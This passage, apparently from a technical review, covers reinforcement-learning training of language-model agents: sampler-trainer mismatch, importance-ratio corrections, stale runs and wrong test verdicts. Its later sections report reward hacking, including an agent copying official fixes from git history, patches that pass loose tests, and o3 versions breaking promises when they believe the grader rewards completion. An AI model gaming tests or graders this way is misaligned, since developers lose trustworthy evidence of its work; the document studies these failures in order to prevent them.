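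In the GRPO experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, recomputing the denominators and using the sampler's recorded values both failed. VeXact kept the training reward at around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed denominators, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the recorded values, it fell to about 0.4 but didn't collapse completely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also found that recomputing the denominators skewed the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones.

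Using the sampler's record corrects the denominator, but the trainer still calculates gradients with its own version of the model, so an update can improve the trainer's probabilities without improving the sampler's. In the first ten steps of another test, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The reward curves are better evidence than this comparison because the zero is surprising. Tokens share weights, and *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* found that the sign of the advantage poorly predicts a token's movement.

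A useful monitor of the mismatch between sampler and trainer has to use the probabilities that the sampler recorded. In the experiment with recomputed denominators, the KL estimate compared the trainer's current probabilities with the trainer's earlier ones. This left out the mismatch, and the estimate looked normal for 700 steps while the reward fell. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* reports that training is stable when the KL divergence between sampler and trainer stays below 0.01, but this threshold can catch only large faults because it is more than 30 times the level that Liu and colleagues started from.

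### Capping the ratio

The usual correction multiplies each token's update by the mismatch ratio, which is the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's under the same weights. A few very large ratios can dominate the update. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated that for one trained model, exact correction made the upper bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as high as it was without correction. Most trainers therefore cap the ratio. Liu and colleagues, for example, limit their combined ratio for mismatch and changed weights to 2.0.

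Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap affects the wrong tokens. They describe the disagreement by a factor D, the trainer's odds for the token divided by the sampler's. If p is the trainer's probability, the mismatch ratio is

p + (1 − p) × D

Suppose D is 3. The ratio is 2.8 at p = 0.10 but only 1.02 at p = 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would limit the first ratio but not the second, although the two programs differ by the same D in both cases. D varied little with the model's confidence in their measurements, so they cap D instead, which makes the cap on the ratio tighter for confident tokens. If D can't exceed 2, the ratio can't exceed 1.90 at p = 0.10 or 1.01 at p = 0.99.

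This method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested. But the cap becomes so tight for near-certain tokens that rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities trigger it. Without a minimum width for the cap, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

Capping each token's ratio may not be enough if a whole run has drifted. In the VeXact study, the best correction combined this cap with discarding runs whose total mismatch was too large, and it came close to the results of exact matching. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from *MACO-RL*'s) had less success with such corrections in *Beyond Precision*. Capping each token's ratio prevented a collapse, but most of the other versions they tried only delayed it, and the model then did worse than with no correction.

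Discarding whole runs also causes problems when training agents. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit and a single such token disqualifies the run, the rule keeps 82% of 2,000-token runs but only 14% of 20,000-token runs. It would therefore remove most long runs, including many that exhausted their budget. The agent would then learn less about finishing on time, much as it does when the trainer masks timeouts.

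### Expert routing and sampling cut-offs

Some of the largest mismatches occur in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. At each layer, a router picks the experts with the highest scores. If two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can make the sampler and the trainer pick different experts, which produce quite different outputs. Yu and colleagues found that the logits of an ordinary model differed only slightly between the two programs, while a mixture-of-experts model had many more extreme differences. These became more common as the programs picked different experts at more layers.

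*DeepSeek-V3.2* avoids this by recording which experts the sampler used and making the trainer use the same ones. DeepSeek calls this Keep Routing and says it was crucial for stable training. The trainer therefore needs a record of the experts as well as the log-probabilities. Some tools now export both, including the sampler described in Together AI's *RL Training*. Using the same experts removes the sudden jumps, but the sampler and trainer still round differently within each expert.

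Another mismatch arises when the sampler excludes unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the total is 0.9. The sampler drops C and draws A with probability 0.67 and B with probability 0.33. A trainer that ignores the cut-off still gives A 0.6, so the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 0.9, even with identical weights and perfect arithmetic. The error always lowers the ratio, so after 100 such tokens the ratio for the whole run would be about 0.00003.

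DeepSeek's remedy, Keep Sampling Mask, records which tokens the sampler kept, and the trainer rescales probabilities over only those tokens. The trainer's calculation then excludes C, so penalising A raises B's logit and leaves C's unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't directly push probability towards tokens the sampler had ruled out.

A simpler solution is to sample from the full vocabulary during training, as Liu and colleagues do, and use top-p only for testing. Baseten advises against top-p, though it can apply some other cut-offs in the trainer. For custom losses, it recommends no cut-off and a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

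### Matching the arithmetic or lowering the learning rate

Matching the arithmetic removes the source of the mismatch, whereas capping and replaying only reduce its effects. VeXact shows that this matching can keep training stable, but using a fixed order of calculation is somewhat slower. Liu and colleagues' partial match caused no slowdown, but it wasn't enough by itself to stabilise their agents.

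*Beyond Precision* challenges the idea that the mismatch is mainly a numerical fault. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and saw the mismatch and gradient noise grow together until training collapsed around step 300. When they cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed low. Random rounding errors shouldn't depend on the learning rate, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that large, noisy updates move the model to regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

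Lowering the learning rate from the start would slow early progress, so the scheduler starts lowering it only after a sudden increase in response length. This increase came at around step 100, when responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The scheduler multiplies that step number by about 1.8 to set an interval, then halves the learning rate at each interval until it reaches a tenth of its original value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the first cut came at step 204. This schedule kept training stable and raised peak accuracy for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models.

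These results show that the learning rate affects the size of the mismatch, but they don't show that the arithmetic is harmless. The VeXact runs stayed stable when only the sampler's arithmetic changed. The two findings are consistent if rounding errors disturb the updates, which in turn make the model more sensitive to rounding. Breaking this cycle at either point could prevent a collapse. Training with VeXact at several learning rates would show whether large updates can still cause a collapse without a mismatch to amplify.

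The learning-rate schedule is harder to apply to agents because its warning sign is a sudden increase in response length. An agent's runs can also grow because it has learned to test its work or because the trainer masks timeouts. Matched arithmetic doesn't need this signal, but a lower learning rate requires no changes to the sampler and can be combined with any of the other corrections.

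## Whether failures from an older version of the model can be penalised safely

Even if the sampler and the trainer used identical arithmetic, they would assign different probabilities to a run that began before the latest update. This happens often with long agent runs, and the mismatch causes more problems for penalties than for rewards.

### Why agents' runs arrive late

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every run in a batch to finish before it updates the model. This wastes little time when responses take about equally long, but one agent may submit after two minutes while another is still running tests an hour later. Most of the GPUs then sit idle until the slowest run ends. Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting the sampler start new runs while the trainer updates the model.

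In Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues used two GPUs for training and six for generation, and sent the new weights to the sampler after every update. A run could last 90 minutes, and in their faster set-up an update took 11.6 minutes. The model could therefore change seven times during one run, so that the first turns came from one version and the last turns from another. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that runs also become more out of date after they finish, because the trainer keeps updating the model while they wait to be used, and with GRPO a finished run has to wait for the slowest run in its group.

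Hu and colleagues distinguish between lag, the number of updates since the version that generated a run, and drift, how much the token probabilities have changed. A lag of four updates may be harmless at a low learning rate and serious at a high one.

### Penalties that outlast the mistake

In the earlier file example, the model chose the right file in 25% of runs, and a baseline of 0.25 gave each pass +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Suppose training has since raised that share to 99.9%. Only one fresh run in a thousand would fail, and the average push from failures on the log-odds of the right file would be 0.00025. But three quarters of the old runs are failures. If the trainer reuses them without an importance ratio, their average push is 0.187, which is 750 times as strong, even though the model now rarely makes that mistake. The old passes contribute only 0.0002, because the model already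 chooses the right file almost every time.

In this example, the extra push only makes the model more certain of the right file. But a language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so a strong push against a mistake it no longer makes can damage unrelated text.

This happens because, as Le Roux and colleagues explained, repeatedly penalising a recorded failure can improve the training objective without limit, unlike repeatedly rewarding a recorded success. Suppose a failed run has a reward of −1 and its probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Counted per old run, the true objective improves by 0.99, out of a possible 1. Without a ratio, the trainer instead maximises −log π(run), which improves by 4.6, and by another 4.6 with each further hundredfold fall in probability.

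### Different weights for old successes and old failures

Le Roux and colleagues proposed tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) in March 2025. It averages the following quantity over the old runs:

weight × R × ∇log π(run)

Each successful run has a weight of 1. Each failed run is weighted by its importance ratio, capped at 1, so the penalty shrinks as the current model becomes less likely to repeat the failure. For example, a failed run with probability 0.1 under the older model and 0.001 under the current one gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 1.

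The table compares the weights under several methods, treating a run as a single action.

| Method | Success, 0.1 → 0.001 | Failure, 0.1 → 0.001 | Failure, 0.001 → 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE without a ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE with the exact ratio | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The exact ratio gives the correct average gradient, but a failure that has become more likely can dominate the update, so TOPR caps the ratio for failures at 1. The exact ratio also gives almost no weight to a success that the model is now unlikely to write. TOPR gives that success full weight so that the model can recover it. With these changes, TOPR no longer follows the true gradient of the success rate.

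Le Roux and colleagues first tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B. For GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems and trained on this fixed collection. REINFORCE without a ratio improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions lacked the phrase that marks the final answer. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better than REINFORCE and PPO, and training on successes alone was stable, but these two methods finished well below TOPR. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR almost doubled the untrained model's pass@1. They also compared TOPR on MATH with success-only training and with a variant that applies the capped ratio to successes as well as failures.

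The ratio mattered more than the cap in these tests. REINFORCE with the exact ratio did as well as TOPR in the standard set-up, where about a third of the solutions were wrong and the trainer limited the size of each gradient. With 60% wrong solutions and a gradient limit a hundred times looser, the exact ratio made the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it.

Responses in these tests had at most 512 tokens. On much longer runs, TOPR can remove almost all of a failure's penalty. If the probability of every token in a 20,000-token run falls by just 0.1%, the run's ratio is about 0.000000002, and the failure has effectively no penalty. Rounding alone could have a similar effect. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02 per token, as assumed earlier, a few very large ratios keep the average at 1, but the typical ratio for a run of this length is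 about 0.02. A typical failure would then lose 98% of its penalty before the model's weights had changed. Training an agent with TOPR as written might therefore be close to training on successes alone.

### What a baseline does to old runs

With old runs, the average of ∇log π is no longer zero, so subtracting a baseline changes the average update. In the file example, suppose the older model chose the right file 25% of the time and the current model chooses it 50% of the time. Over the old runs, the average gradient on the log-odds is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.25, which points towards the older model's behaviour. Subtracting a positive baseline therefore pushes the current model away from that behaviour, while subtracting a negative one pushes it closer.

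AsymRE, a method from Meta, deliberately uses this by setting the baseline below the group's average. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this amounts to adding a second loss, which trains the model to imitate the older version's responses, whether right or wrong. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives another justification, that lowering the baseline is equivalent to assuming the most pessimistic rewards consistent with the old data.

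Under the formulas in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), lowering the baseline by 0.1 in a group with two passes out of eight raises the advantage of each pass from +0.75 to +0.85 and that of each failure from −0.25 to −0.15. Lowering it by 0.25 removes the penalty. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) therefore describes the method as closely related to scaling the penalties down when rewards are pass-or-fail. The two methods differ, though, when every run in a group fails. The group's average is then 0, so a baseline of −0.1 gives each failure an advantage of +0.1, and the trainer makes all eight failures more likely. An agent trainer would have to skip such groups.

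Le Roux and colleagues used the baseline for the opposite purpose. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of c gives each success a weight of 1 − c and each failure a weight of 1 + c. If half of the runs succeed, a baseline of 0.7 reduces the successes' share of the total weight to 15%. TOPR's accuracy was highest when this share was between about 10% and 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the solutions were correct. Mean-centring always gives successes and failures equal total weight.

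So AsymRE works by weakening penalties and TOPR by strengthening them, which makes sense if the danger comes from penalties that don't fade. AsymRE has no ratio to weaken an old penalty, so it needs a gentler one from the start. TOPR can use a heavy penalty because its ratio removes the penalty once the model is unlikely to repeat the failure. However, the 10–20% range comes from short maths answers, and agents often start with a success rate in or below that range anyway.

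In a related test, the team kept only the first correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% with uniform sampling to 79.6%. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were rare and each one was useful for training.

### DeepSeek's rule for discarding old failures

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, published in December 2025, describes a rule that discards some failed runs instead of reducing their weight. For each run, the trainer subtracts each token's current log-probability from the one the sampler recorded, then averages the differences over the run. It discards the run only if the advantage is negative and this average exceeds a threshold, so it keeps every successful run, however old.

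Averaging makes the rule usable on long runs. In the 20,000-token example, the average difference is 0.001, so a threshold of 0.01 (chosen here for illustration) would leave the penalty for the failed run at full strength. Because the comparison uses the sampler's record, it reflects both changed weights and numerical mismatch.

The rule discards only failures that have become less likely under the current model than they were under the older one, and keeps those that have become more likely. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while failures far from its current behaviour can mislead or destabilise it. A mistake that has become more common is certainly still the model's own. But the rule leaves PPO's clipping in place, which sets no upper limit on the penalty for a token that has become much more likely, so the danger from very large penalties remains.

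Discarding failures also unbalances the advantages in a group. If two runs pass with an advantage of +0.75 each and six fail with −0.25 each, the advantages sum to zero. If the mask then removes three failures after the trainer has computed the advantages, as DeepSeek's formula implies, the passes still total +1.50 but the failures total only −0.75. The update therefore gives more weight to imitating the successes than to avoiding the failures, much as it does with a lower baseline.

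DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilised some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but gives no figures.

### Evidence that old successes can also do harm

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind *MACO-RL* and *Beyond Precision*, tested the one-sided idea in *CARM*. They started from a flaw in averaging signed differences. If one token has become ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the two differences cancel and the run looks unchanged. In one maths response of 8,619 tokens, about 90% of the total change cancelled this way. CARM averages the absolute differences instead, and masks any run whose average is too large.

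They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, once on maths and once on programming problems checked by running tests. In one version, they followed DeepSeek in applying the mask only to runs with a negative advantage. The first row of the table comes from the paper's main comparison, and the other two come from this experiment.

| Runs that the mask can remove | AIME 2024–2026 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
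| None | 70.42% | 38.46% |
| Failures only | 60.28% | 42.22% |
| Successes and failures | 75.63% | 50.58% |

Masking both successful and failed runs beat masking failures alone by 15 points on maths and 8 points on code. For each version, the team reported the checkpoint that scored highest on the benchmark itself, which inflates every score, but the gaps are too large for this to explain them. On maths, masking only failures was worse than masking nothing.

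That last result may have more to do with the balance between successes and failures than with the successes being old. CARM masked about 52% of this model's responses in its main maths experiment. If the one-sided version removed a similar share of the failures and none of the successes, the successes would have had about twice the total weight of the failures. The programming result fits this explanation less well, because the one-sided mask still beat no mask there.

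At least for this model and score, the experiment refutes the view that a trainer can safely keep every success however much the model has changed. It doesn't refute DeepSeek's rule, because CARM's score uses absolute differences, which ignore the direction of the change. CARM's one-sided mask therefore also removes failures that have become more likely. DeepSeek's rule keeps these failures, which are the mistakes most worth penalising. The experiment also doesn't show that old successes are as dangerous as old failures, since no version masked only the successes. A direct test of DeepSeek's rule would use its signed score with and without the condition on the advantage, removing the same share of runs each time.

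The setting also differs from agent training. The model wrote single responses of at most 16,384 tokens, and the runs became stale because the trainer split each batch into small parts and updated the model after each one. The training software removed the penalty on any token in a failed response if the token's ratio exceeded 3, so the most extreme penalties couldn't occur in any version.

In FlashREINFORCE, Hu and colleagues also mask both successful and failed runs. They score each run by averaging, over its tokens, a KL divergence that compares only two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths at a lag of about four updates. After almost 5,900 updates, it scored 33.7% on two years of AIME problems with the mask and 30.6% without it. In a test on another model, they masked individual tokens by the same score, and training collapsed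 after about 1,200 updates. They explain that removing a token from the loss doesn't remove it from the context in which the model wrote the remaining tokens.

Their mask rejected only 0.13% of runs at one setting, compared with more than half in CARM. Both studies mask both signs, but they differ in how much they discard. They report one relevant test on agents, using the household tasks of ALFWorld. Removing both the mask and the importance ratio cut the success rate after 40 updates from 81.0% to 35.0% on familiar layouts and from 77.6% to 27.6% on new ones. Old runs clearly needed some correction there, but the test doesn't show whether the mask or the ratio made the difference.

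### Weighting each token and keeping its gradient

CISPO, a loss that MiniMax introduced in 2025, corrects for the older model token by token. For each token, it multiplies together the advantage, the log-probability and a weight, which is the token's importance ratio capped at a maximum. The trainer detaches this weight, meaning that it treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The cap limits how strongly a token counts but, unlike PPO's clipping, doesn't remove the token's gradient.

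For a penalised token with a ratio of 0.7, CISPO applies 0.7 times the normal penalty, while PPO applies none. At a ratio of 10, CISPO with a cap of 2 applies twice the normal penalty, while PPO applies ten times. CISPO therefore limits the weight of tokens that have become more likely, but its penalty still shrinks towards zero as tokens become less likely. It weights successes in the same way, so it lacks TOPR's help for successful runs that have become less likely under the current model.

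Liu and colleagues used CISPO for Arctic-SWE, but gave any token whose ratio exceeded 2 a weight of 0 instead of 2. This affected only about one token in 100,000, but some of those tokens had ratios above 500. In full-scale training on repair tasks, the average score on SWE-bench Verified was 54.0% with this change and 52.6% with the ordinary cap, a difference within the variation between runs.

In the 20,000-token example, each token has a ratio of 0.999, so CISPO, which weights each token separately, applies almost the full penalty, while TOPR, which weights the whole run, applies almost none. CISPO's approach seems more sensible for agents. The current model would almost never reproduce all 20,000 tokens exactly, but it would choose each one with nearly the same probability as the older model did. However, token weights can't correct for the history before each token, and the older model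 may have reached situations that the current one would avoid.

### When the score itself is out of date

A run's result can also become stale evidence about an action even if the probability of that action hasn't changed. Suppose an older model failed in 80% of the runs in which it first opened the wrong file. The current model opens that file just as often, but it has learned to correct the mistake and now fails in only 40% of those runs. An old failure still penalises the first action at full strength, because the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one is 1, even though the failure came from later steps that the current model would handle better.

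*COPC* (2026) calls this advantage staleness and corrects for it as well as the usual mismatch in probabilities. It builds on PPO, which uses a second model to predict the reward throughout a run. An action's advantage depends on how those predictions change later in the run, and COPC scales the influence of these changes according to the importance ratios, within limits. It also masks tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. The paper reports better and more stable results on tool-using maths and search, with steps 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous PPO. GRPO can't make this correction directly because it gives the whole run one score and has no predictions to adjust.

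### Keeping runs fresh

A trainer can also prevent staleness by discarding runs above a certain age or by delivering them sooner. At first, Liu and colleagues discarded any group that was more than four updates old. Many groups exceeded this limit because the system assigned requests to the six sampling engines without regard to their load. GRPO needs all the runs in a group, so one slow engine could make a whole group too old.

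They changed the scheduler to send each new group to the engine with the fewest unfinished runs, and limited how many runs an engine could hold at once. The table compares training before the change with 40 updates after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stale runs discarded per update | 27 | 0.8 |
| Average lag, in updates | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Time per update, in minutes | 22 | 11.6 |
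| Time waiting for a batch, in minutes | 18.8 | 8.2 |

The disagreement between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities also fell by about a third, without any correction to the loss. The change made training faster and its data more recent. Discarding old groups is a worse remedy because it wastes finished runs and removes the slowest tasks most often, so the model trains less on long repairs.

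Switching to new weights in the middle of a run creates another source of staleness. The sampler stores intermediate results to avoid rereading the whole context for every token, and after an update these still reflect the old weights. When Liu and colleagues used stored results that were ten updates old, the model's predictions shifted nearly six times as much as rounding alone would explain. They therefore discard the stored results after each update and recompute them from the text.

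It is still unclear how much staleness a trainer can tolerate. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, compared synchronous training of Qwen3-8B-Base with asynchronous training, with the limit on how far generation can run ahead set to 2 or 8. Ordinary GRPO and several methods designed for old data reached similar maths scores, which suggests that clipping is often enough. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows a collapse at a lag of 10 updates, even though the trainer used whole-run ratios capped at 8. A few runs came to dominate the updates, then the model changed abruptly and its reward dropped. The two studies used different training set-ups, so they don't establish that the safe limit lies between 8 and 10.

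For software agents, the best evidence on the age limit itself comes from Arctic-SWE. After the scheduling changes, Liu and colleagues compared age limits of four and eight updates, and the average scores on SWE-bench Verified were 53.8% and 53.2%. In an earlier configuration, doubling the limit had cut the share of discarded runs from 1.8% to 0.1%, while the average age rose only from 2.3 to 2.4 updates. With good scheduling, few runs come near either limit, so the comparison provides little evidence about what would happen if most failures were eight updates old.

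## What happens when the tests give the wrong verdict

An importance ratio can correct how much an old run counts, but it can't correct a wrong verdict on whether the run succeeded. The verdict comes from the tests, which can be wrong in two ways. A false pass gives a reward of 1 to work that doesn't solve the task, and a false fail gives a reward of 0 to work that does.

Either could happen in the aiohttp example. If the agent deletes the check on route names, `test.test:test` works, but so does any nonsense name, and the run passes if the tests don't include an invalid one. If the agent instead repairs the check properly, the run can still fail because one test requires the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentions.

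### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

In the earlier group, two runs succeed and six fail. The table gives the GRPO advantages when every verdict is right, when the tests wrongly pass one of the six failures, and when they wrongly fail one of the two successes.

| Run | All verdicts right | One false pass | One false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success that passes | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Failure that fails | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
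| Misjudged run | none | +1.29 instead of −0.58 | −0.38 instead of +1.73 |

The false pass makes the model more likely to produce a wrong patch. It also raises the group's average reward, which increases the penalty on each of the five real failures by about a third. The false fail penalises a correct solution and reduces the penalty on the real failures.

Wrong verdicts do the most damage in groups where every run should have received the same verdict. If all eight runs are wrong and one gets a false pass, that run gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, although the group should have produced no gradient. On a task too hard for the model, an exploit may therefore be the only thing it learns. If all eight are right and one gets a false fail, that correct run gets −2.65. If the only success in a group gets a false fail, the group produces no gradient and the model learns nothing from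 that success.

Whether training ignores or penalises failed runs changes which test error matters more. When a model learns only from successes, a false fail just discards a correct run, but a false pass teaches the model to imitate an incorrect one. Training only on penalties never rewards a false pass, but each false fail makes the model less likely to repeat a correct run. GRPO learns from both successes and failures, so it is exposed to both errors.

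### Random errors and exploitable ones

Suppose the tests pass a share a of the wrong runs and fail a share b of the correct ones, at random and regardless of how the agent went about the task. If the true success rate is p, then

measured success rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

The gradient of the measured rate is (1 − a − b) times the gradient of p. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, the average update under mean-centring has 70% of its proper strength. Random errors make training slower and noisier, but they don't change the average direction of the update.

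A loose test passes the same wrong patch every time. The measured success rate is the probability of a real fix plus the probability of such an exploit, and training raises both. Both get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the fix, and the agent can learn the exploit first if it is easier to find. Rerunning the tests, as Golubev and colleagues did, catches only random errors, so it misses this one.

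### How often repair tests are wrong

For Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues gathered 21,099 repair tasks from three public collections, including R2E-Gym. They first applied the usual check, that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the official fix, which left 17,861 tasks. This check doesn't involve running the tests on wrong patches, so it can't reveal tests that would accept them.

They then gave each surviving task to an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B, along with the official fix, the tests and a shell. The agent had to decide whether the official fix resolved the issue, whether the tests checked what the issue asked for, and whether the issue stated everything the tests required. To answer the second question, it had to write alternative patches and run them through the training scorer.

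On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward. Liu and colleagues rejected these tasks, along with 4,028 whose tests were too strict or checked something else and 926 whose official fix didn't resolve the issue. They kept 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose issues the agent had rewritten because the tests required behaviour the issues never mentioned.

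The 30% is the share of tasks that an agent could exploit, not the share of runs in which it does. A loose test does no harm until the model writes an incorrect patch that passes it, which becomes more likely as the model tries more patches during training.

### What better tests change

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the 7,500 curated tasks and, separately, on 7,500 tasks that had passed the execution check but failed the audit. Training on the curated tasks gave a higher score on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints they compared. By step 250, the model had solved 35.3% of the curated tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 23.8% of the tasks that failed the audit. This comparison probably overstates the practical benefit of an audit, because every task in the control had a known fault, while an unaudited collection would also include good tasks.

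In a second, cleaner experiment, the team took 4,889 of the tasks with loose tests and changed only the tests, keeping the issue, the code and the official fix. Each added check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, and the official fix still had to pass. The team then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones.

The model trained with stronger tests did better at every checkpoint. It scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests had reached no more than 55.5% by step 350. During training, however, the first model appeared to do worse, having fully solved 29.0% of its tasks by step 250, compared with 40.9% for the second. Much of that difference presumably comes from exploits that the original tests counted as solutions. A rising training reward is therefore poor evidence of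 progress when the tests are weak.

Most of these comparisons used a single training run per version. They also don't isolate the effect of penalties, because changing a false pass to a failure simultaneously removes a reward, adds a penalty and reduces the penalties on runs correctly marked as failures.

Stronger tests can't catch every kind of cheating. Liu and colleagues found that a Qwen3.8-27B agent cheated in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. In 17 of these, it found the official fix in the project's git history, which was still in the container. A copied fix is correct, so it will pass any sound test, and rewarding it teaches the model to look for the answer. After the team removed the later history from every container and blocked network access, they found no cheating, and the share of issues resolved fell from 65% to 50%.

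### Correct answers marked wrong

The best measurements of false fails come from mathematics, where a program compares the model's answer with a reference. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models independently judged 38.5% of these rejected responses to be correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. Common causes of the false fails were ordinary words in the answer and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

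Xu and colleagues then tracked the errors during GRPO training on 5,000 hard problems, with eight responses to each. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models. So for 15% of the problems, the trainer discarded a group that contained a success. The gap narrowed later, as successes became more common.

Even moderate error rates can have this effect on hard tasks. If a model solves a task in 10% of its runs, 43% of groups of eight runs contain no success. If the checker also rejects 40% of the correct runs, the measured success rate falls to 6% and the share of groups without a recorded success rises to 61%.

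Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks answers the rules have rejected. It made training faster and raised pass rates by up to 10% on a test set the team built from problems with hard-to-check answers. The experiment both recovers the discarded groups and stops penalising correct answers in mixed groups, so either change could explain the improvement. Execution avoids most notation problems because a test runs the code instead of comparing text. The equivalent fault in software repair is a test that accepts only one of several correct behaviours.

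### Adding a learned judge to the tests

A judge model that reads the whole run might detect both incorrect solutions that pass the tests and correct ones that fail. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a run had resolved its issue. The judge's score, s, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 + s for a run that passed the tests, −0.5 + s for an unfinished run, and s for any other failure.

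With this reward, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. With the judge alone, the agent improved faster early in training but performed worse by the end.

Under this formula, the judge can reduce the effect of a wrong verdict but can't rank a failed run above a passing one, because a pass always gets a reward of at least 1 and a failure at most 1. Suppose the judge scores correct patches 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. In the group with one false pass, mean-centring gives each real success +1.15 and the false pass +0.45, where tests alone would give all three +0.63. In the group with one false fail, the rejected correct run gets 0.9 against an average of 0.5. Its advantage is therefore +0.40, compared with −0.13 from tests alone, so training makes that run more likely instead of less.

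It is unclear how much of the 3-point gain came from such corrections. The judge also gives different scores to runs with the same test result, so groups in which every run fails or every run passes now produce a gradient. Shum and colleagues also used test results to label the runs they trained the judge on, so it may have learned some of the tests' mistakes.

In the main experiment, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated judge solved 15.0% of Terminal Bench, half the 30.0% solved by an agent trained on tests alone. Two early versions of the judge were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but training improved smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The version that led to the collapse was worse at separating successes from failures in general, and its scores matched the real chance of success less closely.

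Like the formatting reward in Carrino and colleagues' tests, graded scores can make a failed run more likely. If the judge gives seven failed runs 0.1 and an eighth 0.5, the eighth gets +0.35. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent this by keeping the baseline at or above the lowest score that counts as correct. If that score is 1, the eighth run gets −0.50 and the others −0.90. They trained models to rate answers to maths or coding problems, and this limit on the baseline improved performance on whichever kind a model hadn't trained on.

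### From exploiting tests to pleasing the grader

Reward hacking usually means unintended behaviour that earns a high reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on that reasoning. An agent that considers faking a test result, decides that a grader would catch it, and then solves the task honestly is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

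Ordinary training can't penalise that agent, because its run looks like an honest run and earns the same reward, so both get the same advantage. The two runs differ only when the model believes that the grader rewards something different from what the model's developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such beliefs on purpose. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

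| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader preferred. The same method gave a similar result for false passes. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, and it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

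The o3 comparison shows that reward-seeking grew during one reinforcement-learning run. It doesn't show which part of the updates caused the growth, because no version was trained without negative advantages. The effect may also depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the effect.

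An Anthropic study from November 2025 examined what else a model learns when production training rewards it for hacks. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that such training increases misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. This is relevant to the harm false passes can cause, but it isn't evidence that penalising failures is harmful.

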